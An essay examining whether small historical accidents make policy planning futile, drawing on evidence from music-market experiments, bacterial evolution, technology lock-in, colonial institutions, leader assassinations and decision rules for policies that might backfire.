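Suppose a country has about 2,000 road deaths a year, and that the number varies unpredictably from year to year with a standard deviation of 100. The government is considering a lower speed limit that would save 50 lives a year on average. If the yearly variations are independent and follow a bell curve, a year with the new limit has only a 64% chance of seeing fewer deaths than a year without it. The chance rises to 87% when comparing ten-year totals, and to 97% when comparing thirty-year totals.

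Whether a particular crash happens can depend on something very small. A driver who stops for coffee may avoid a lorry that would have hit her. A lower speed limit will change the timing of almost every journey, so it will cause some crashes as well as prevent others, and nobody will be able to name the people it saved. But we have no reason to expect the changes in timing to cause more crashes than they prevent, while the lower speeds will make crashes less severe wherever the limit applies.

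Klaas describes a similar experiment in Vancouver. Researchers gave cash to a randomly chosen group of homeless people, while another group got social support such as temporary housing and drug treatment. According to Klaas, the people who got cash were much more likely to be living in their own homes six to eight months later, and less likely to use drugs, though he says he doesn't know why. Comparing the two groups let the researchers estimate an average effect without tracing what caused any one person's outcome. As Klaas acknowledges, the comparison couldn't show that the same policy would work in another city or decade.

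The same reasoning applies to events that may happen only once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent of what happened in earlier years. Nobody can say which quarrel or false alarm would start one. The chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

A policy that halved the yearly risk would reduce this to 39%, even though nobody could predict the date or cause of a war in either case. But it is hard to know whether a policy would halve the risk. A government can't compare thousands of centuries the way it can compare thousands of roads, so it has to rely on theory and near misses.

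### When later is easier to predict

Much of the futility argument's appeal comes from the idea that the future gets steadily harder to predict the further ahead we look. In Bostrom's counterexample, it may be very hard to say where a traveller is an hour after she sets out, but after five hours we can be confident that she has arrived.

Her arrival is predictable because she is trying to get there. If a road is closed, she takes another, so most accidents change her route but not where she ends up. In this case, planning makes the future more predictable. Unlike the marble in the bowl, she could have chosen to end up somewhere else. Her example is encouraging for planners, but it assumes that she has a good map and that nobody is trying to stop her.

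Bostrom applies a similar idea to technology. He conjectures that if scientific and technological work continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, engineers can say something about the distant future by studying which machines the laws of physics allow, without knowing who will build them or when. This partly answers Popper. But Bostrom doesn't claim that we can predict how people will use these capabilities, and he thinks the order in which technologies arrive may matter, and governments often most want to influence that use and order.

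*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides some direct evidence about long-range political forecasts. It cites several writers, including James Gleick and Nassim Taleb, as holding that path dependence and sensitive dependence together make such forecasts impossible. In 1988 and 1997 the researchers asked small groups of specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

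Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table compares the forecasters' average scores with the score from giving the overall rate of change as the probability every time, although nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters | Same overall rate every time |
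|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists and non-specialists beat the overall rate on both subjects. Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

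The study by Tetlock and colleagues is good evidence that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but weaker evidence that it usually works, because they deliberately chose things that change slowly. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The study also tested how well people could predict events, not the effects of a policy.

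### Influence without aim

If small causes can decide large outcomes, then policies can too, since a law is at least as large a cause as a passing cloud. Klaas writes that "We control nothing, but influence everything" (quoted in Khalilova's 2024 review of *Fluke*).

Klaas's story about Kyoto includes a successful plan. Stimson had no idea in 1926 that his holiday might save a city, but in 1945 he set out to save Kyoto, and he did. The bombing mission also allowed for bad luck. Meteorologists had wrongly forecast clear skies over Kokura, but the crew had a second target, so the cloud changed which city they destroyed without preventing the attack.

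A defender of the futility argument can accept all of this and reply that influence is useless to planners who can't predict its effects. The holiday may have done as much to save Kyoto as the meetings with Truman, but nobody could have recommended it for that purpose. A butterfly's wingbeat can similarly lead to a tornado without making one any more likely. If most policies are like the holiday, governments influence everything but can't choose policies to bring about the outcomes they want.

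This reply seems to be the best version of the argument, because pointing out that unpredictable outcomes can have predictable odds doesn't answer it. The defender denies that we know how our policies change the odds, and is right about some policies but not all. Stimson knew how his request would change the odds in 1945 because only a few people and a few weeks stood between the request and its result. We can know the direction of a speed limit's effect because the limit acts in the same way on millions of journeys and researchers can measure the effect.

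People can also be confident about the direction of an effect and be wrong. Gilman gives the example of the modernisation theorists who dominated American social science in the 1950s and 1960s. They expected the forces that they thought had made Western countries modern to lead the rest of the world to the same political and economic system. Gilman thinks they overestimated how far those forces would have the same effects elsewhere, and underestimated the role of choice and accident. A government that relied on their theory would have thought it knew where its policies would lead.

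Sometimes it is reasonable to expect that many acts together will help, even though nobody knows which one will. The biochemist Katalin Karikó was almost forced out of academia in the 1990s because her research on mRNA seemed useless. That research later became the basis of Covid vaccines. Klaas concludes from this that funders can't tell which research will matter, and he suggests awarding some grants at random. But his suggestion makes sense only if funding many projects makes useful discoveries more likely, which is a prediction about the effect of a policy.

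### Which plans does the argument threaten?

The futility argument is strongest against long, detailed plans. Suppose a plan requires twenty things to happen in order, and each has a 95% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The plan has only a 36% chance of working. If one step fails, the instructions for the later ones may be useless. Over several decades, a new discovery may well make the whole plan out of date.

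A goal that people can reach in several ways is much less vulnerable. If there are four routes to it, each with a 40% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will work. Each route is far less reliable than each step of the blueprint, but people are much more likely to reach the goal. The argument is also weak against policies such as speed limits, which aim to change an average and so don't depend on any particular event.

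The argument's implications are less clear when a policy's unplanned effects might outweigh its planned ones. A speed limit changes the timing of journeys, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and some of those children may do great good or great harm. We can write the expected value of a policy as F + R, where F is the part we can foresee and R is everything else. If we should expect the good and bad remote effects to cancel out, R is zero and the government can decide based on F. But if R might be far larger in size than F, and we have no idea whether it is positive or negative, we can know that the speed limit saves lives without knowing whether it does more good than harm.

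## How much has history turned on small causes?

The argument that planning is futile starts from the premise that large outcomes depend on small causes. Stories like the one about Stimson's holiday in Kyoto make this plausible, but writers choose them because they are striking, so they can't show how often it is true. Better evidence comes from experiments that run the same process many times, and from historical cases where something close to chance put similar places on different paths.

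### Eight markets for the same songs

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have got lucky, and its sales figures fit both explanations. Finding out which is right would require releasing the book in several copies of the world and comparing its sales.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, of Columbia University, did this on a small scale with pop songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while visitors in each world could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded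 each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

The independent group showed how popular each song was when nobody could copy anybody else. In the worlds where people could see the download counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads. A song's share also varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

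In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) describe running the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a list ordered by number of downloads. They report that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the grid, and almost a 50% chance when it headed the list. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song is equally successful and close to 1 if one song gets all the downloads. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds with the grid, and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the eight with the list.

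Someone who ran such a site could therefore predict that a ranked list would make success more unequal, but not which songs would benefit. The two runs differed in audience as well as layout, since 36% of the visitors were women in the first and 74% in the second. But when Salganik and Watts later repeated the ranked version with 2,930 older and more international visitors, 38% of them women, inequality was about as high as in the second run. This suggests that the layout mattered more than the audience.

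The audience did affect which songs succeeded. The songs' average rankings correlated at 0.93 between the first two runs, but only 0.52 between the second and third. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second run, but fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older visitors.

### Do early accidents last?

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, doubts that the differences between the worlds would have lasted. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the independent group's ranking. The later ranking was closer to the independent one in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly what he would expect if visitors had ignored the download counts.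 With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the roughly 0.75 he would expect without any influence.

His explanation is that a worse option keeps its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A on its merits, but 95% of the first group choose it by luck. If the next group is the same size and people give equal weight to their own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of them will choose A. Its overall share then falls to 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose it, and its overall share keeps falling towards 15%.

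Van de Rijt tested this with seven choices between pairs of pictures, song fragments or texts. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead and recruited enough people to let the process settle. The option that more people chose independently won every time.

In an earlier experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) secretly inverted the song rankings partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, and found that the better one was catching up in all of them when the experiment ended. Both findings can be true, because a false lead can attract real downloads while it shrinks.

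Van de Rijt's result applies when popularity influences people's opinions but doesn't change what they get. It doesn't apply to Arthur's competing technologies, which become more useful as more people adopt them, or to a shop that stops stocking whatever sells badly. Salganik and colleagues also expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertisers and critics add to it.

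### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould estimated how much chance might affect evolution. If luck decides which ten of a hundred body designs survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. His claim that replaying the history of life would produce a very different world has since inspired experiments.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and gave them identical flasks with a little glucose to live on. Every day his group moved a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, and every 500 generations they froze a sample, which they could later thaw and restart. Although mutations occur at random, all twelve populations evolved larger cells and grew much faster than their ancestor.

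The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to use it, after about 31,500 generations, and its numbers then rose several-fold.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski asked whether this population had simply been the first to get a very rare mutation. If so, any earlier version should have had the same chance. They replayed the population's evolution from frozen samples of different ages. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells evolved the ability, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved it significantly more often, though still rarely. Blount and his colleagues concluded that some earlier mutation had made the new ability possible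 by generation 20,000.

Anyone who wanted bacteria that eat citrate could now improve their chances by starting with a later sample, but they know this only because of the replays. At generation 20,000, nobody looking at the twelve flasks would have had a reason to pick out the one whose bacteria would later evolve to eat citrate.

### Keyboards and railways

Nobody can rerun the history of a technology, so economic historians have argued over single cases, most famously the QWERTY keyboard. In Paul David's account, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert summarises it, the keyboard's designers were partly trying to prevent jams in an early typewriter that soon went out of use. QWERTY spread because the first schools and manuals for eight-finger touch typing happened to teach it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn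 QWERTY. David thought this had kept out better keyboards, such as the one August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were unreliable. They cited other studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most, and argued that retraining typists would never pay. They also pointed out that early manufacturers competed fiercely and that typists using other keyboards had won well-known speed contests. They inferred that QWERTY had succeeded because it worked well.

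Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right about retraining, although he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. But they never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY got ahead. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but didn't show that any did. Whether an accident decided the outcome therefore depends on who taught the early typists, which neither side has fully established. QWERTY's quality can't settle the question, because an accident can also select a good keyboard.

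The width of railway tracks is a clearer case. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle where the rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although most engineers have preferred a wider one. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, and Puffert finds no significant part of the world that has moved away from its early gauges.

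Both the width of the track and the number of widths in each region were contingent. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Railway companies there moved to a single standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, but Spain still has its own gauge, and conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Agreeing on a standard would have been cheap at the start, but many builders were then thinking only of local traffic and had little reason to match other regions' gauges.

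Governments can sometimes move an industry off a technology it is stuck with. British railways kept using small coal wagons well into the twentieth century, although the historian Scott estimates that replacing them and related equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

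### Would somebody else have invented it?

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray went to the same office. If Bell had fallen ill that week, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had independently described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found some such effort for 105 inventions (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another, and inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in 1831. Potter admits that he often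 had to guess whether two inventors had worked independently.

For ordinary discoveries, the rate is much lower. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of patents.

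Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a probability p of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is

(1 − p)^20.

This is between 54% and 67% when p is 2% to 3%, but only 12% when p is 10%. Clancy thinks the higher value of p may be more accurate for important ideas, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. The main discoveries would therefore probably still be made without any one person, but most of the details would not.

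Wars give some idea of what happens when researchers cannot copy one another. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85% from their prewar level, and the topics the two sides studied grew further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

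The discoveries most at risk of being missed are those that nobody recognises as important until later, since few people are looking for them. Karikó's work on mRNA may have been one. Potter is less worried, because he found that multiple invention was common even though his list includes inventions whose value became clear only afterwards, such as electrical induction. But he calls this weak evidence, and his list would also leave out any important discovery that everybody missed.

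Simultaneous invention also tests only a limited kind of contingency. Bell and Gray both worked on the telephone, which shows that it didn't depend on Bell. But they both grew up in a world with telegraphs, patent offices and a theory of electricity, so their work doesn't show that the telephone would have appeared if history had diverged a thousand years earlier.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy considers how contingent the path of technology is. It is contingent in that there are vastly more ways to combine existing technologies than anyone could try, inventors explore them haphazardly, and technologies that get an early lead tend to keep it. On the other hand, only a small share of the combinations may be useful, people can discover the same laws of nature by many routes, and human inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. Clancy concludes that the main types of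 technology would probably appear eventually in any history where people keep inventing things, but that policy can greatly affect their timing, order and details.

A government that persuades one inventor to abandon an important technology should expect at most to delay it, though a delay can matter a great deal. But in an obscure line of research, the loss of a single grant might mean that nobody makes the discovery for decades.

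### The legacy of colonial rule

Research on colonial institutions offers evidence that early choices can matter for centuries. *Under the Thumb of History?* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2014) reviews this research, including a 2005 study by Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer of land taxes in British India. In some districts, the British made local landlords responsible for collecting the tax, while in others each farmer paid individually. The choice depended largely on the ideology of the official in charge and on which ideas were fashionable in Britain when it conquered the area. The systems were set up at least 150 years before the study and had been gone for about fifty, yet the former landlord districts still had lower crop yields, fewer schools and hospitals, and tenser social relations.

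Melissa Dell (2010) studied the mita, a system of forced labour in Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in mines. Dell compared households on either side of the mita area's boundary. Places near the boundary tend to have similar soil, climate and access to markets, so a sudden difference across it probably reflects the mita. She found that households just inside the boundary are about 25% poorer today than those just outside it.

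Both studies trace the effect to landholding, but in India districts under landlords did worse, while in Peru large estates seem to have helped the areas outside the mita. This was because the estates' owners had secure property rights, whereas people inside the mita had neither large estates nor enforceable rights of their own. So a colonial official who knew that his decision would matter for two centuries might still have chosen the wrong system.

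An effect can also last a long time without being accidental. The Indian study is evidence of both persistence and contingency, since a different official might have chosen a different tax system. The mita lasted too, but it was not an accident, because Spain wanted labour for its mines and would probably have taken it from nearby communities whoever was in charge. Chance may still have determined which side of the boundary a particular village fell on.

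Not all institutions last. Banerjee and Duflo cite six African countries that became independent after 1945 with the highest score for legal and political limits on their rulers. Three lost that score within five years, and only Mauritius still had it after thirty. A determinist could say that these constitutions failed because deeper forces brought back rule by a small elite. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson defend a view like this. They argue that elites use power to gain wealth and then use that wealth to keep power, and that only lucky countries escape.

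### Kelly's criticism of persistence studies

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many findings of persistence are statistical illusions. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, so a map of some historical condition will often match a map of modern incomes even if the two are unrelated. Standard tests treat every place as a separate piece of evidence, so they underestimate how often this happens by chance.

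If a study covers 100 districts in ten regions, and the districts within each region are practically identical, the researcher really has only ten observations. The true margin of error is then about √10, or 3.2, times as large as it seems. A result that seems to be four standard errors from zero, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries, is really only about 1.3 away, which chance would produce more than one time in five.

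In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen studies from leading journals with artificial noise that had similar values in neighbouring places. For most of the studies, the noise often explained modern outcomes better than the real variable had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

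One reply to Kelly is that studies like Dell's already compare neighbours, so they should be less vulnerable to broad geographical patterns. This is a good reason to trust such a design more in principle, but he found that studies with sophisticated designs did no better on the whole than simple ones. Another reply is that his adjustments can remove real effects along with false ones. Empires imposed their institutions on whole regions, so removing the differences between regions also removes part of what those institutions did.

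The second reply seems right, but it shows only that an effect might be real, and researchers still need a way to tell it from noise. Documenting how the effect persisted, as Dell tried to do with land rights, makes a stronger case than a correlation alone. Kelly's criticism mostly casts doubt on the claim that the distant past still shapes incomes today, and it has little bearing on whether events were contingent when they happened.

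### When leaders die

In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. He had finished early because fog made him take a train home instead of a plane. A single case can't show how much leaders matter in general, even if the weather did change history that evening.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways, so Jones and Olken compared what happened after successful and failed attempts. Once somebody has fired a gun or planted a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck.

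A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions. Successful attempts also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way.

Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts on autocrats provides some of the best evidence that tiny causes affect national politics, since a few inches in a bullet's path can decide whether an attempt succeeds. It also shows that such an effect can have a predictable direction. Among 100 autocrats who were attacked, we would expect about 13 more transitions to democracy if all of them died than if all survived, though nobody could say in which countries. Part of this difference may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives may respond with repression. The comparison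 also doesn't show what would have happened without any attempts.

In an earlier study, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democrats. Both studies suggest that a country's course depends less on who leads it when courts, parties and elections limit what the leader can do. A country can therefore make its future depend less on accidents by limiting the power of any one person.

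### Broad features and details

In most of this evidence, outcomes are less contingent when we describe them broadly. A few songs always took a large share of the downloads, but which good song came top varied from world to world. All twelve populations of bacteria adapted to their flasks, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. Major inventions often had several independent inventors, while a technical standard like the railway gauge could depend on where one engineer had worked. Over much longer periods, insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved wings, but the wings are structured differently.

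In *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, Harris (2019) reviewed several cases for the Sentience Institute. He thought that the industrial revolution probably didn't depend much on accidents. He also thought that some kind of radical change in France was less contingent than the outbreak of the First World War, but that the exact course and results of the French Revolution were just as contingent. Harris relied mostly on other people's summaries, and the experts disagree. When the researcher Nick Beckstead asked historians whether the industrial revolution was inevitable, he found no consensus even on which causes had been essential.

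Policymakers sometimes care about details that a broad description leaves out. In the song experiment, success was similarly unequal in every world, but which bands succeeded varied, and that mattered to the bands. Likewise, it may be nearly certain that people will develop a particular technology but highly contingent who controls it first. Accidents can also change broad features. For example, the death of one autocrat can affect whether a country becomes democratic.

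This question is hard to answer mainly because we have only one history. Suppose one theory says that a technology was certain to win, and another says that it had a 50% chance. A single win is only twice as likely under the first theory as under the second, so anyone who began with a strong opinion can reasonably keep it. If we could observe eight separate worlds and the technology won in all of them, that result would be 256 times as likely under the first theory. Jones and Olken could learn something about the effect of leaders because they had 298 assassination attempts to compare, but we don't have even two industrial revolutions that began independently.

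Banerjee and Duflo think we cannot tell from the data whether political institutions develop mainly according to deep laws or through accidents and decisions, and they doubt there will ever be enough data to settle the question. They then ask how people should act without knowing the answer.

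## Should we act as if policy makes a difference?

Banerjee and Duflo think that since policy might matter, policymakers should assume that it does and try to choose well. This is a working assumption, meaning that people can act on it without knowing that it is true or fully believing it. Banerjee and Duflo were answering historical determinists, who think policy can change very little, rather than people who think tiny accidents change everything, so their argument has limited force against the claim that planning is futile.

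### Determinists and their critics

Auguste Comte, arguably the father of historical determinism, thought that history followed "invariable laws". The historian Arnold Toynbee mocked the opposite view as "just one damned thing after another". According to Banerjee and Duflo, determinists accept that accidents happen and that an event as large as colonisation can change a country's path. But they think such events are rare, and that even wars and revolutions often change little except who is in power.

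Some determinists explain this stability by economics. Marx thought that economic competition had destroyed feudalism and would destroy capitalism. If elites entrench themselves as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, they will probably undo most reforms. In the Philippines, more than half of congressmen and governors have a relative who held elected office before them. Term limits there made individual politicians less likely to stay in power, but not their families. Other determinists emphasise culture. People in the parts of Africa where the slave trade was most active still trust their relatives, neighbours and governments less than people elsewhere do.

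The determinists' critics agree that institutions last, but deny that some deep force must be holding them in place. Change may be slow just because many people would have to change at once. For example, two sides in a civil war may both want peace but keep fighting because each fears being attacked if it disarms. If so, peacekeepers who guarantee a truce could do a lot of good at a fairly low cost.

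Formal rules can also change what look like fixed features of a culture. In 1992 India amended its constitution to reserve a third of the seats in the lowest level of rural government for women, and the places with reserved seats at any one time were chosen at random. The women who took these seats adopted policies closer to what women wanted, although sceptics had expected them to do what their husbands told them. Voters remained more likely to elect women after the reservations had moved elsewhere. In villages with reservations for at least two terms, girls also got more education.

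### Why the data may never decide

Banerjee and Duflo illustrate the problem with the Mississippi flood of 1927. White farmers abused black workers in the refugee camps, many workers left for good, and the farmers had to replace cheap labour with machines. In 1970 the flooded counties were still considerably more mechanised than their neighbours. This looks like an accident that changed a society, but a determinist can reply that the South was already close to a tipping point, and that the same flood a few decades earlier would have changed nothing.

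The evidence for determinism has a similar weakness. Banerjee and Duflo point out that studies of institutions in dozens of former colonies examine a single event, in which a few European countries with similar aims colonised much of the world during one period.

### The case for acting anyway

If the evidence can't settle whether policy makes a difference, Banerjee and Duflo tentatively recommend that a pragmatist take what they call the naive approach, which is to support whatever seems right on its merits unless it would obviously help the "bad guys". The alternative is to give up trying to improve things because any effort might end up helping the wrong people. They call it "a safer choice" to assume that people can make political systems better or worse by design. They don't explain why, but presumably it is safer because reformers waste some effort if determinists are right, while giving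 up could mean missing large improvements if determinists are wrong.

Banerjee and Duflo also think there is less reason for pessimism than determinists suggest. Infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa fell by almost a third between the late 1960s and the early 2000s, despite the region's wars and dictatorships. In India, the median wage gap between the historically most disadvantaged castes and tribes and everyone else fell from 36% in 1983 to 21% in 2004–05. They concede that these figures don't show what would have happened under other policies.

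Experiments provide better evidence. During Afghanistan's 2010 election, researchers photographed the vote counts posted at 471 polling stations and compared them with the totals officials later reported. The numbers differed at 78% of the stations. The researchers had sent a random selection of stations letters announcing that they would make this comparison, and politically connected candidates received about a quarter fewer votes at those stations than at the others.

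A determinist could say that elites allow only the reforms that don't threaten them, so they would have stopped the letters if their hold on the country had been at risk. Banerjee and Duflo reply that elites have less foresight and unity than this view assumes. Elites miss opportunities, fight among themselves, and sometimes sacrifice the interests of future elites to protect their own. In the 1970s the Indonesian dictator Suharto greatly expanded schooling, which may have helped create a country less willing to tolerate dictators. It would have been odd for Indonesian liberals to oppose the schools just because Suharto wanted them.

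In this argument, accidents leave room for policy. Banerjee and Duflo see the Mississippi flood as a hopeful sign that a society which seemed fixed could change, though someone who thinks planning is futile could also treat it as a warning that nobody knows which events will matter. Ballinger records that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the idea of historical necessity for a similar reason, because he wanted to allow for contingency and free human action.

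### Two working assumptions

Anyone who deliberates about policy seems to make at least two working assumptions: that our acts make a difference to the outcomes we care about, and that their effects are regular enough for us to aim them. A minister deciding whether to build a school needs both. If the school would change nothing, her decision doesn't matter. If it would change a great deal, but in a direction she couldn't guess, her decision matters but she has no way to make it well.

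Banerjee and Duflo's argument mainly supports the assumption that our acts make a difference. Besides the flood, they discuss a drought in Mexico between 1907 and 1910. There was more fighting in the areas it hit hardest during the revolution that followed, and then more land was redistributed there, in a form that gave politicians a source of patronage. Those areas are still poorer today, whereas the flood helped to modernise farming in its region. The effects of both lasted for decades, which suggests that small causes can matter, but neither case would have helped anybody to choose a policy in advance.

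The same defense does not work for the assumption that we can aim. If the effects of policies follow no pattern, then acting on a pattern we think we see is no worse on average than choosing blindly. But if the effects are regular and we have misunderstood them, our policies will tend to do the opposite of what we want, and we would do better to leave things alone.

The reason to think we can use policy to get the results we want comes from studies like those of the Afghan letters and the Indian councils, where the policy had roughly the effect its designers intended. These studies are evidence about the effects of particular policies, mostly over a few years, and can't show that policy in general works as intended.

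### When is it worth trying?

A simple decision rule shows how the two assumptions work together. Let p be the probability that a policy can make a difference at all. If it does, it backfires with probability q, doing harm h, and otherwise works, bringing benefit b. Trying it costs c whatever happens. It is worth trying if

p[(1 − q)b − qh] > c.

Suppose the policy costs 5 and has only a 10% chance of making a difference. If it does make a difference, it either produces a benefit of 100 or backfires and does harm of 100. If the chance of backfire in that case is 20%, the expected gain before costs is 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 6, so the policy is worth trying even though it will probably achieve nothing. If the chance of backfire is 40%, the expected gain is 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2, which is less than the cost.

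| Chance of backfire | Expected gain if p = 0.1 | Expected gain if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 60 |
| 40% | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Determinism and contingency thinking affect different parts of the rule. A determinist thinks p is low. Banerjee and Duflo can answer that p doesn't have to be high: if the chance of backfire is 20%, any p above about 8% is enough. Someone who thinks policies are like the butterfly's wingbeat may agree that p is 1, but thinks a policy is as likely to do harm as good. The expected gain is then zero, however likely policy is to matter.

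The rule also shows that we shouldn't take "assume that policy matters" too literally. If a policy costs 5 and has a 40% chance of backfiring, someone who treats p as 1 will expect a gain of 20 and go ahead, when the true expected gain is only 2. The assumption is a safe shortcut only when the policy costs almost nothing, because then p affects the size of the expected gain but not whether it is positive.

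A similar argument in moral philosophy avoids this difficulty. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) considers theories on which no action is better or worse than any other. He concludes that we should reject them as a basis for action, however probable they are, because if such a theory is true, we lose nothing by ignoring it. His argument is still contested, partly because the principle behind it may lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Unlike these theories, determinism about policy doesn't make every option equally good, since it is better not to pay for a reform that will achieve nothing.

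The cost of trying also includes what the same money and attention could have done elsewhere. In the example, a policy with an expected gain of 6 passes the test, but a government that could get a gain of 8 from vaccines for the same cost should buy the vaccines. The rule could also favour whoever makes the most extravagant promises, because a large enough benefit can make up for any small probability. A promised benefit of a billion gives an expected gain of 100 even if the chance of success is one in ten million. But a policy that could do that much good could probably also do enormous harm, so h should rise with b.

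Even then, b and h include only the effects that somebody can foresee, so the rule assumes that the others cancel out.

### Policies that backfire

In December 1971 Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, facing an economic crisis and pressure from the International Monetary Fund, devalued the currency by 44%. Most economists would have approved, because the exchange rate was far too high. But the high rate had helped Ghana's governments channel money to people in the cities, whose support they needed. Riots followed, and two weeks after the announcement the army overthrew Busia and reversed the devaluation.

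Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, use this case to argue that good economic policy can make bad politics. They criticise several economists, including Banerjee and Duflo, for supposing that good economics is good politics. Their point is that a policy today changes who has power tomorrow, and so changes later policies. If x is today's policy and y(x) is the policy that follows from the new balance of power, a government should care about

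W₁(x) + W₂(y(x)),

where W₁ and W₂ are the welfare of society now and later. Economists who recommend whatever is best for W₁ may do more harm through W₂ than they do good.

Acemoglu and Robinson also use the example of Russian privatisation in the 1990s. In 1995 the government borrowed from banks and put up its shares in twelve very profitable companies as collateral, with no intention of repaying the loans. The banks then bought the shares in auctions where outside bids were ignored or disqualified. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that privatisation was at first good for the economy, but they think it also created a small, very rich group that most Russians considered illegitimate, and that the backlash helped bring about Vladimir Putin's authoritarian rule.

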